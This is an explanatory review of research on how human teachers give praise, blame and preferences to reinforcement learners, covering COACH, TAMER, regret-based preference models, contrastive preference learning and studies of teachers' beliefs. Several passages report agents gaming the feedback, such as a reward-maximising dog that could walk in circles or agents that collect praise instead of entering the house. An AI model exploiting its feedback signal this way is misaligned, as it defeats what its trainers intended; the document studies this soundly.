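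The experiment is weaker evidence for the advantage in particular. The researchers computed no values, so they could test only whether the ratings had the right sign. An action that an agent always takes in a given state has an advantage of 0, yet the dog that took the same route on all three walks was rated significantly below zero, the lowest of the three dogs. The instructions asked for the fastest route, and the teachers probably also judged the dog against that standard. A fixed standard such as regret would explain their criticism of this dog, but not their praise for the dog that had improved.

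The prediction that the teacher will praise the formerly bad dog for stepping aside also assumes that the teacher expects the dog to finish the detour. The advantage of a step is calculated as if the agent returns to its old policy straight afterwards, and under that policy the dog might have walked through the green cells anyway.

### Three habits of trainers

Behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to give more praise for bigger improvements, reduce praise as the learner masters an action, and reward imperfect behaviour if it is a step towards something better. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the advantage reproduces all three patterns.

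Suppose the agent in the two-route example takes the short route with probability p. Then V = 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p, so the advantage is 4(1 − p) for the short route and −4p for the long one.

| Short route taken | V | Advantage of short | Advantage of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 2.4 | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| 90% | 5.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 |
| Always | 6 | 0 | −4 |

An agent that rarely takes the short route gets strong praise when it does, because the improvement is large. By the time it takes that route 90% of the time, the praise has shrunk to +0.4, and it eventually reaches 0. The teacher can therefore stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over. Criticism of the long route grows over the same period, because that route's result falls further below what the agent normally achieves.

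A middle route of 6 steps, worth 4, illustrates the habit of rewarding imperfect steps. While the agent nearly always takes the long route, V is close to 2, so the middle route has an advantage of about +2 and the teacher praises it. Once the agent nearly always takes the short route, V is close to 6, so the middle route's advantage is about −2 and the teacher criticises it. MacGlashan and colleagues call this habit "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' algorithm of the same name.

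Under any policy, exact advantages sum to zero when each is weighted by how often the agent takes that route, because V is the average of the Q values. At 90%, for example, 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0. A teacher who gave exact advantages would therefore give as much criticism as praise over time. Human feedback seems to differ, since nearly all the teachers in Knox and Stone's records gave more praise, but the comparison is rough because key presses record the strength of a reaction only crudely.

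### From the policy gradient to COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and named it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from value estimates. The policy has parameters θ, and π(s,a) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. If ρ is the return the agent can expect from the start, a standard theorem gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest:

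∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) × Σ_a ∇π(s,a) × Q(s,a)

Here ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to θ, and d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted.

Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s,a) leaves the result unchanged. The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so when some rise, others fall by the same total, and the terms containing V(s) cancel. The advantage A(s,a), which is Q(s,a) − V(s), can therefore replace Q(s,a).

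The agent takes only one action at a time, so it updates θ after each one. It divides by the action's probability, because otherwise frequent actions would count too much:

Δθ = η × A(s,a) × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

In an ordinary actor-critic method, the agent also learns a critic, a value function that it uses to estimate the advantage from rewards. COACH puts the teacher's signal f in the advantage's place:

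Δθ = η × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

A COACH agent has neither value estimates nor an approval model. If the teacher's signals equal the advantage on average, its policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it further.

In the two-route example, if a single parameter θ sets the probability of the short route as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), then ∇π/π is 1 − p for the short route and −p for the long one. When p is 0.5, the advantages are 2 and −2, and θ rises by η whichever route the agent takes, since 0.5 × 2 and −0.5 × −2 both equal 1. When p is 0.9, taking the short route raises θ by only 0.04η, while taking the long route raises it by 3.24η. The average increase, weighted by how often the agent takes each route, is 0.36η, which is η times the slope of V at that point.

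Because of the same cancellation, COACH's success with human teachers doesn't prove that their feedback is the advantage. If a teacher adds a fixed amount to the feedback for every action in a state, that amount has no effect on average, provided that each signal adjusts only the action it follows. A teacher who signalled Q, or who added constant encouragement to the advantage, would therefore teach the same policy as one who signalled the advantage itself.

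### COACH on a robot and in Minecraft

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a small grid where the direct path to the goal crosses six cells that carry a penalty. A program played the teacher. In one condition, its feedback was the advantage, computed from the task's rewards and the learner's current policy. COACH did best in this condition, and 29% of the TAMER runs showed no improvement in 100 episodes. When the program instead rewarded correct actions regardless of the learner's policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

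One of the researchers then trained a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. To cope with that speed, the real-time version of COACH applies each feedback signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of the five and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

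The researchers traced the forgetting to the way TAMER handles weaker praise. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, so they rewarded it once, and it drove off. That single reward was smaller than the feedback TAMER had learned to predict for staying still, so the update lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive signal makes an action more likely. But the trainer knew the theory and deliberately reduced the praise, so these trials don't show how people normally give feedback.

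*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a deep neural network and tested it in Minecraft. The agent saw only the screen image and had to find a gold block in the middle of a room or, in a second task, walk clockwise around the room's edge. Most of the network had already been trained on 10,000 examples of random play to compress such images, so the teacher's feedback had to train only two small layers. The agent also stored each feedback signal with the few steps before it and learned from these records repeatedly. An extra term in the update kept the action probabilities fairly even, so that a few signals could visibly change what the agent did.

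Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block but kept stopping while patrolling, and the original COACH did poorly at both tasks. Two of the authors served as the teachers. Their feedback was mostly negative at first and became rarer as the agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign of policy dependence. However, feedback to Deep TAMER also became rarer, and a teacher who only points out mistakes will also give less feedback as the agent makes fewer of them.

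### What the convergence proofs assume

The original COACH ignores the discount factor, γ. It weights an update at the tenth step as much as one at the first, as if γ were 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* gives a five-state example in which the best first move is left when γ is above 0.6 and right when it is below. COACH cannot account for this difference. The paper's variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ to the power t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. It also applies each feedback signal to every earlier action in the episode.

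The paper proves that E-COACH converges when the teacher's feedback is the task's reward, the advantage, or 1 for correct actions and 0 for others. With advantage feedback, letting each signal also affect earlier actions does no harm on average, because later advantages average zero whatever the agent did before.

The proofs assume a perfectly consistent teacher. To give exact advantages, the teacher would have to know the agent's policy at every moment, but people can only estimate it from what they see. The proofs also require γ to be below 1 if the task can go on forever. They guarantee only that the policy settles at a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small changes would still improve the policy.

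For feedback of 1 and 0, the proof adds up the signals over infinitely many steps, so no policy can collect more than one that always does what the teacher wants and gets 1 at every step. The argument can fail if the feedback stops at the goal. Suppose a teacher wants the short route and γ is 0.9. The four correct steps of that route have a discounted total of 3.44. The first step of the long route gets 0, but the agent cannot turn back, so each of the next seven steps is the correct one available and gets 1. The long route's discounted total is 4.70, so E-COACH would favour it. Knox and Stone found the same problem when agents added up human praise.

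### Praise and blame as messages

A rival account holds that people use praise and blame to tell the learner what to do. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe a learner suited to such a teacher. It considers every policy π\* that the teacher might be trying to teach, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule:

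P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

The product runs over all the signals so far, and each factor is the probability that a teacher with that target would have given that signal. In the simplest version, which resembles Advise, the teacher rewards actions that match the target and punishes those that don't, regardless of the agent's current policy.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a toddler trying to open a box. Her mother smiles to encourage her and then has to leave, but the toddler keeps trying until she succeeds. If the smiles were only a reward, she should lose interest once they stopped. She carries on because she took them to mean she was on the right track. Punishment may work similarly, since *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect harmless punishments with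 a clear message to be as effective as harmful ones.

In the experiments by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, people taught virtual dogs to follow a path past a garden and into a house. When 39 people rated isolated steps, 36 gave feedback that a reward-maximising dog could have exploited by walking in circles. Some praised every step along the path, even in the wrong direction, and about as many praised only the correct steps. Ho and colleagues suggest that the first group may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

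Another 540 people trained agents that learned from their feedback, including a virtual child in one experiment. Some agents treated the feedback as messages. Others treated it as reward, and either learned their values by Q-learning or computed them from a known map. People taught the whole task to the agents that treated feedback as messages. The reward-maximising agents learned to stay on the path, but they often collected praise there instead of entering the house, and their teachers did not reduce the praise in response. This is strong evidence that people don't intend their feedback as a reward for the learner to add up. It doesn't count against the advantage model, which does not assume that they do, and which Ho and colleagues did not test.

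People also give feedback on actions that the agent has not yet taken. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot used their feedback as rewards for Q-learning. Teachers could click on an object to give feedback about it, and for eight of them, fewer than half of these signals concerned the object the robot had just used. Fifteen gave feedback on an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, and rewarding one makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. An advantage measures the value of an action that the agent has taken, so it cannot describe such a hint, and an algorithm that treats the hint as an advantage will credit the wrong action.

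About 70% of the signals were positive, and several teachers said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Feedback also became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, whereas the advantage model predicts that praise will fade. Thomaz and colleagues attribute the increase to teachers being encouraged when they realised that their feedback was helping.

### Telling the accounts apart

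Feedback can depend on the agent's policy without following the advantage, because a teacher may be planning ahead. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs that learned values by Q-learning. Each dog started next to its home, at the end of a row of four tiles, and the teacher had to get it to walk home from every tile. The fastest method is to drive the dog to the far end and then teach it to come back. At first, the teacher therefore rewards steps away from home or punishes steps towards it, which is the opposite of feedback that followed the advantage. People fell short of this optimal strategy, and did best with dogs that learned fast and gave little weight to future rewards.

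The decline in praise is a more direct test. If praise only marks an action as correct, it shouldn't fade, because a correct step stays correct however often the dog takes it. Ho, Littman and colleagues, who reported early versions of two of the dog experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, accept that their model doesn't fully explain the decline.

Yet praise fades much more slowly than the advantage does. In the two-route example, the predicted praise for the short route falls from nearly 4 to 0.4 by the time the agent takes it 90% of the time, and then to 0. Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that improved over four days and then followed the path perfectly for seven. If praise matched the advantage, these teachers would have had almost nothing left to praise by the fifth day. Instead, on a scale from −1 to 1, their praise for correct steps along the path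 declined steadily from about 0.9 to about 0.4. Misjudging the dog does not explain this, because the teachers' ratings of its ability while it was improving closely tracked its real ability, with an average correlation of 0.93.

A message account could allow for a slow decline if teachers say less about what the learner already knows, and Ho, Littman and colleagues suggest extending their model this way. It would still differ from the advantage model in the feedback it predicts for rare mistakes. As the agent goes from choosing at random to always taking the short route, the advantage of the long route falls from −2 to −4. A teacher who follows the advantage should therefore criticise an expert twice as harshly as a beginner for taking the long route, while a teacher who is only marking the action as wrong has no reason to treat them differently.

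## Predicting choices between two behaviours from regret

Many systems ask teachers for preferences between short clips instead of praise or blame. To predict these preferences, the logistic rule needs a score for each clip. The return is the natural score for a complete route, but a clip of a second or two usually stops long before the goal, so most of what makes the behaviour good or bad happens after the clip ends.

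### Three ways to score a clip

The most common assumption is that teachers add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the larger total, called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that teachers instead judge clips by regret, which measures how good the agent's decisions were. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a third possibility, that teachers judge how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened during the clip.

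For a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state sₙ, the three scores without discounting are

Partial return: Σ r

Negated regret: Σ A\*(s,a) = Σ [Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)]

Change in expected return: Σ r + V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀)

The sums are over the steps in the clip. A\* is the optimal advantage, the advantage under the best possible policy. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. Each model applies the logistic rule to the difference between the two clips' scores.

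Suppose a teacher compares the first two steps of the short route with the first two steps of the long one.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V\* at the start of the clip | 6 | 6 |
| V\* at the end of the clip | 8 | 4 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −4 |
| Sum of optimal advantages | 0 | −4 |

The partial return model predicts an even split because each clip shows two steps with a reward of −1 each. The other two models give a difference of 4, so at a temperature of 1 they predict a probability of about 0.98 that the teacher will choose the short route. If the clips showed both routes from start to goal, the partial returns would be −6 and −2, and all three models would predict about 0.98. The choice of model therefore matters mainly when clips stop early or start in different places.

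Knox and colleagues give an example in which the clip with the higher partial return seems to be the wrong choice. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash lowers its reward, while the scrape lowers the reward in the second.

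Regret and change in expected return always agree when every action has a certain outcome, but they can disagree when outcomes depend on chance. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can take 0 for certain or gamble on a coin toss. If the toss wins 9 or loses 10, it is worth −0.5 on average, so declining is the better decision. The regret of gambling is 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses, and the regret model gives a probability of 0.62 that the teacher prefers a clip of the agent declining. Under change in expected return, a winning toss scores +9, so the teacher is predicted to almost certainly prefer it to declining.

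### Human choices in a delivery task

Knox and colleagues built a driving game on a 10-by-10 grid to test the models on people. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some cells contain a coin that adds 1 or a roadblock that subtracts 1. The researchers computed all values from their complete model of the game.

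The teachers were workers on Mechanical Turk. They learned the rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. For each pair they could choose either clip, say the two were the same or say they couldn't tell. The researchers started with 143 people and removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test, then another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers. The second filter probably removed many careless answers, but it would also have removed anyone who understood the rewards and disagreed with them, so the data come from teachers who broadly accepted the task's rewards.

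Knox and colleagues measured fit by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a model assigned to the teacher's actual choice. They fitted each model's temperature on part of the data and tested the model on the rest.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability for each actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

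Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Two features of the data make both models look worse than they might elsewhere. An answer of "same" counts as half a vote for each clip, so no model can get a loss below 0.69 on it. The researchers also chose many pairs on which the two models disagreed. This helps show which model is better, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how well either would predict choices between ordinary clips.

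There is also more direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more. The rank correlations were at least 0.3 in the two groups with enough pairs to test.

The researchers then hid the rewards and tried to recover them from the choices. For each learned reward function, they computed the best policy and scored it by the game's true rewards. With about 180 or more choices, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model nearly always did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

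Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. With the first 1,437 choices alone, its learned rewards led to worse driving than random moves. A known weakness is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. Suppose the reward for every step in the two-route example rose by 2, from −1 to 1. The long route would then be best, worth 18 compared with 14 for the short one. Yet the partial return of every two-step clip would rise by the same 4 points, so the model would predict the same choices.

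The regret model's predictions would change, because the long route would then have no regret. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices made according to regret is enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They also prove that partial return lacks this guarantee.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The usual way to learn from choices is to fit a function g that scores each step, so that the clip with the larger sum of g is the more likely choice. An agent then learns with g as its reward. But fitting g this way doesn't establish that it is a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that if teachers judge by regret, the function that best explains their choices is the optimal advantage.

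The mistake is harmless if g equals the optimal advantage exactly. Every step of the short route then gets 0, while the long route gets −4 on its first step and 0 on the rest, so an agent that adds up the scores takes the short route. Adding up action values gave totals of 30 and 44, which made the long route look better. This can't happen with advantages because the best action in every state scores 0, so extra steps can't raise the total. The same policies are best whatever the discount factor.

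Treating the advantage as a reward can speed up learning because it penalises the agent immediately for a bad decision. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, Q-learning needed less experience when rewarded with the learned advantage than with the task's true reward.

A learned g contains errors, though, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule out a constant error. Suppose g is too high by 2 at every step. The short route now totals 8 and the long one −4 + 16 = 12, so an agent that adds up g takes the long route, even though the teachers preferred the short one. An agent that compares only the next step, as TAMER does with its approval model, gets 2 for the short route and −2 for the long one, so it still chooses correctly.

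The error can also create the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found in models of human praise, which keep an agent from finishing. If every loop has a negative total instead, the agent will try to finish even when the task rewards carrying on. The 2023 study by Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid tasks, with simulated teachers who judged by regret. Adding up g and comparing only the next step performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those 75.

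The researchers reduced the problem by including clips that continued after the task ended, when every further step earned 0. This moved the best g in each state closer to 0 but did not bring it all the way to 0. Making every attempt last equally long also helps, because a constant error then adds the same amount to every attempt.

Developers of chat models often fit g to people's choices between replies and train the model to produce high-scoring replies, without counting the effect on later turns. If g is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, and Knox and colleagues find no good justification for that. If g is instead an optimal advantage, choosing the reply with the highest g is already the best policy for the whole conversation.

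### Fitting a policy directly

A program that learns advantages does not need a reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and learn the policy without learning a separate advantage function. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If α is the weight of this bonus, the best policy π\* satisfies

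A\*(s,a) = α × log π\*(a|s)

where π\*(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The regret model scores a clip by its total advantage, so the logarithms can take the advantages' place. Without discounting, this gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (Σ_A log π(a|s) − Σ_B log π(a|s))))

The program adjusts π until these probabilities match the teachers' choices as closely as possible. This is supervised learning, so the program never has to estimate a reward or a value.

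In the two-route example, the agent makes only one decision. Let p be the probability that it takes the short route. Every later step has probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so with α at 1 the formula reduces to p. The fitted policy therefore takes each route as often as teachers choose its clip, whether they choose the short one 98% of the time or the long one 80% of the time. The fitting uses only the choices, so the task's own reward cannot outweigh the teachers' preference.

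Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always the best one for some reward function. In the second case, that reward function would favour the long route. The method also avoids the problem of a constant error, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together.

When data are limited, many policies can fit the same choices equally well, including some that favour actions that never appeared in a clip. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip's logarithms less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

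The main tests used six tasks with a simulated robot arm. The teacher was also simulated and estimated regret from an expert agent's learned values. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the program received the robot's state as numbers, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With camera images instead, it did about as well on most tasks as a method that learned a reward first, and trained about 1.6 times as fast.

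A smaller test used 100 or 500 human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots. The researchers first trained a program on these choices, then used it to label many more pairs. The results were mixed. On one hopping dataset, contrastive preference learning scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two methods that learned a reward. On one walking dataset, it scored 48, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking choices didn't follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. Researchers have since built on the method, for instance to learn safe policies in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

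### Changing how teachers judge

A designer can also try to change the teachers' judgements to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested several ways to do this on people recruited to judge clips from grid games like the delivery task. They taught everyone the game's rewards and computed the values from a complete model of the game. Each experiment compared an altered condition with a control group.

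| Change | Target model | People (altered, control) | Did choices fit the target better? | Rewards learned from the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Show each clip's score | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Teach people to work out the score | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Teach people to work out the score | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
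| Teach in one game, test in another | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
| Teach in one game, test in another | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reword the question in a game of chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Better |
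| Reword the question in a game of chance | Regret | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing the scores had a clear effect but is no use in practice, because a designer who could compute them would already know the reward. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, they instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

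In the game of chance, tunnels sent the van to another tunnel at random. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but the wording moved them significantly towards regret instead. Each condition had only about ten people, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Still, the wording of a question can clearly affect what teachers judge, sometimes in ways its author did not intend.

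Training people to use regret may have had smaller effects because their choices already matched it closely. In the experiment that switched games, untrained people's choices matched regret better than trained people's choices matched partial return. The researchers also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants who had learned regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return.

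Teaching people to judge by partial return made their choices more predictable, but the rewards learned from those choices were worse. The researchers attribute this to the fact that choices based on partial return don't reveal a constant added to every reward. The training brought people closer to choosing this way, which leaves out information the learner needs.

### What teachers need to know

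The regret model assumes that teachers can recognise the best available behaviour. Knox and colleagues expected teachers to find this difficult even in the delivery task, which they had designed so that bad moves, but not the best ones, were easy to spot. Several later models replace this assumption. One of them, a belief-based model, uses what teachers think the agent can do.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume only that teachers can roughly predict how the agent they are watching will continue. If that agent follows policy π, the score of a clip without discounting is

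Σ r + V^π(sₙ)

A clip's score is the reward in the clip plus the return the teacher expects afterwards. The model allows for a limited error in that expectation. For the first two steps of each route, the score is 6 for the short route and 2 for the other, so the predicted probability that the teacher chooses the short route is again 0.98.

Unlike change in expected return, this score does not subtract the value of the starting state. If the teacher compares the first two steps of the short route with the last two steps of the long one, the scores are 6 and 8, so the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the teacher prefers the end of the long route. The regret model predicts an even split because neither clip contains a mistake. In 2022, Knox and colleagues tried a similar score, based on the best policy's values, with their human data. Rewards learned with the regret model did as well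 or better.

*RePO*, a method for training language models, assumes that teachers know more. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, define the regret of a step as

V\*(s) − Q^μ(s,a)

where μ is the policy that produced the behaviour. A teacher who judges this way needs some idea of both the best possible result and how the current behaviour is likely to turn out. Someone checking a half-finished solution to a maths problem might therefore reject a sound step because they expect the model to make a mistake later. Ordinary regret would not count that later mistake against the sound step.

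Both proposals predict that a step will look better when a more capable agent takes it, because that agent is likely to do better afterwards. In the virtual-dog experiment behind COACH, teachers did something close to the opposite, rating the same step highest when the dog had previously behaved badly. But they were rating single steps and may have been rewarding improvement. Teachers have less reason to do that when choosing between two clips.

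Assmus and colleagues report that SP3O beat other algorithms in most of their tests on simulated robots and a language model. Kim and colleagues report gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences. These results are stronger evidence that the algorithms are useful than that their assumptions about teachers are correct. An algorithm can perform well with an inaccurate model of human judgement, as the work on mistaking advantages for rewards shows.

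### Testing on simulated teachers

Simulated teachers can easily make thousands of choices, but their choices are not evidence of how people judge. In the robot-arm tests of contrastive preference learning, the simulated teacher judged by regret, and the method assumed this when learning from its choices. The method's success shows only that it works when this assumption is true.

Knox and colleagues also had each model learn from choices it had generated itself in 100 randomly generated delivery tasks. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. This is a good reason to want teachers to judge by regret, but it isn't evidence that teachers do so either, because the models generated the choices.

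Circularity is a particular problem when testing how well values predict approval. A program that applies the logistic rule to the values of the two routes will choose the short one 98% of the time. A researcher who tests the rule on those choices will find that values predict them very well, because the program used the values to make them. Such data can never include a teacher who picks the long route eight times out of ten.

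This way of testing is common. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of research on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors.

Kharyal and colleagues tested a method that learns rewards from ratings, using both simulated and human teachers. The simulated teacher sorted behaviour into bands by its return under the task's own reward, so two attempts in the same band always got the same rating. Eight people rated clips of a simulated reaching arm, a hopping robot or both, with 100 ratings for each task. They chose their own number of rating levels, which ranged from 4 to 12, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns.

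The researchers take this as a sign that human ratings can capture preferences the task's reward leaves out. Some of the variation may also be inconsistency, and some may reflect regret, since two clips with the same return can differ in how good the decisions were. The researchers compared ratings only with return, so they can't separate these explanations.

Despite these differences, agents trained on rewards learned from human ratings did almost as well as those trained on rewards learned from simulated ratings. But Kharyal and colleagues measured success by the task's own reward, which would not have captured anything else the human raters valued.

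## When teachers favour the safer or longer route

Until now the agent in the two-route example has never slipped, so the penalty of 100 for a fall has not affected any value. Suppose instead that on each of the two steps beside the drop it has a chance p of slipping over the edge, which ends the walk. The values again come from working backwards. The last step is still worth 9. On the step before it, the agent pays 1, loses 100 with probability p and otherwise goes on to the 9, so that step is worth −1 − 100p + 9(1 − p), or 8 − 109p. Repeating this for the second step and paying 1 for the first gives

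Q(short) = 6 − 217p + 109p²

The long route is still worth 2. The last column below applies the logistic rule with a temperature of 1.

| Chance of slipping, p | Chance of a fall on the walk | Value of the short route | Probability that the teacher picks the long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 3.84 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 4.0% | 1.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.03 | 5.9% | −0.41 | 0.92 |

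The order of the routes flips near p = 0.019, when the agent would fall about once in 27 walks. On firm ground, no temperature could make the rule fit a teacher who picked the long route eight times out of ten, but the rule fits that teacher well if p is about 0.025.

The teacher's feedback depends on their own estimate of p, which is part of their dynamics belief (what they think each action will cause). If the agent's values are based on a p of 0.01 and the teacher believes it is 0.03, the values will usually predict the wrong choice, and the feedback won't show whether the agent or the teacher is mistaken about the ground.

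### Choosing between two equally good paths

In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) asked ten graduate students to praise or criticise an agent on two small grids. Each grid had two equally short paths to the goal. Pits lined one of the paths in the "pits" grid, while the "blocks" grid had only walls. The agent's moves always worked as intended, so both paths were optimal in both grids. The students all watched the same prepared behaviour and then answered questions about how they had given feedback.

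In the pits grid, six people said they preferred the safer path, mostly because it was "less dangerous" or gave the agent less chance of falling in. The other four said they had no preference, and one of them wanted the agent to know more than one path. In the blocks grid, all ten said they had no preference.

Sahni and colleagues say that 60% of participants preferred to discourage exploration of the risky part. That figure comes from the interviews, and they don't report whether participants' feedback matched these stated preferences. The paths had equal values, so nobody gave up any reward by favouring the safe one. The study therefore shows that some people have a preference where the values predict indifference, which is a weaker finding than a preference for the lower-valued path.

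The researchers then used simulated teachers to see how such a preference affects learning. The agent learned its values by Q-learning and combined them with the teacher's labels by policy shaping. In the pits grid, it learned fastest when the teacher approved only of the safe path. It learned more slowly when the teacher approved only of the risky path, and more slowly still when the teacher approved of both. Its average reward remained significantly below the optimum until episode 109 with the risky-path teacher and until episode 177 with the teacher who approved of both. Limiting the agent's exploration evidently helped, even when it led the agent near the pits.

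*Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, a follow-up with simulated teachers, found an exception. When the agent started each episode in a random cell of a larger grid, approving every optimal path worked best. After about 15 episodes, favouring the risky side began to work better than favouring the safe side, because an agent that has practised near the pits copes better when it starts there. Steering a beginner away from danger can therefore raise the task's own reward, but only if the agent won't need to handle that danger later.

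### Telling people that the ground is slippery

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) changed people's beliefs about the dynamics to test whether those beliefs affect feedback. The 211 participants helped a character called Elfie plan walks to a cookie across 6-by-12-cell maps, each with 12 to 25 holes. The rewards were the same as in the two-route example, with the cookie as the goal and the holes in place of the drop. The discount factor γ was 0.9.

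The researchers computed two optimal policies for each map from a complete model. One policy assumed firm ground, and the other assumed that any cell next to a hole carried a severe, one-in-three chance of slipping towards it. With that chance of slipping, the short route in the two-route example would be worth about −54.

Everyone saw pictures of dry grass and of ice, and the program then assigned each person to one of the two settings. As a baseline, participants drew some plans of their own and rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that followed the edges and on one that kept away from them. A new message then gave them more information. For some, it described stable ground where cliff edges were completely safe. For the others, it described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated the risk of slipping again and gave feedback in three games of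 five rounds each:

- In the comparison game, they chose the better of two plans.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a plan to change its path.
- In the off game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped Elfie's plan at that point and forced a new one from there.

The researchers scored how much closer each person's chosen or altered paths were to the slippery-ground plans than to the firm-ground ones. They then split the message's effect into an indirect part, which came from changing the person's rating of the risk, and a direct part, which did not. The figures below are in standard deviations of the feedback score. A negative number means the "stable" message moved feedback towards plans suited to firm ground.

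| Setting | Indirect effect | 95% interval | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −0.593 | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.327 | −0.547 to −0.149 | −0.662 |

Both direct effects were also statistically significant. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback or between the indirect effects in the two settings.

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, this is strong evidence that the message changed the feedback. The indirect effect needs a further assumption, because they did not assign the risk ratings at random. Someone who rates a path as risky may be a cautious person who would have avoided it anyway. The baseline measures reduce this problem but do not remove it.

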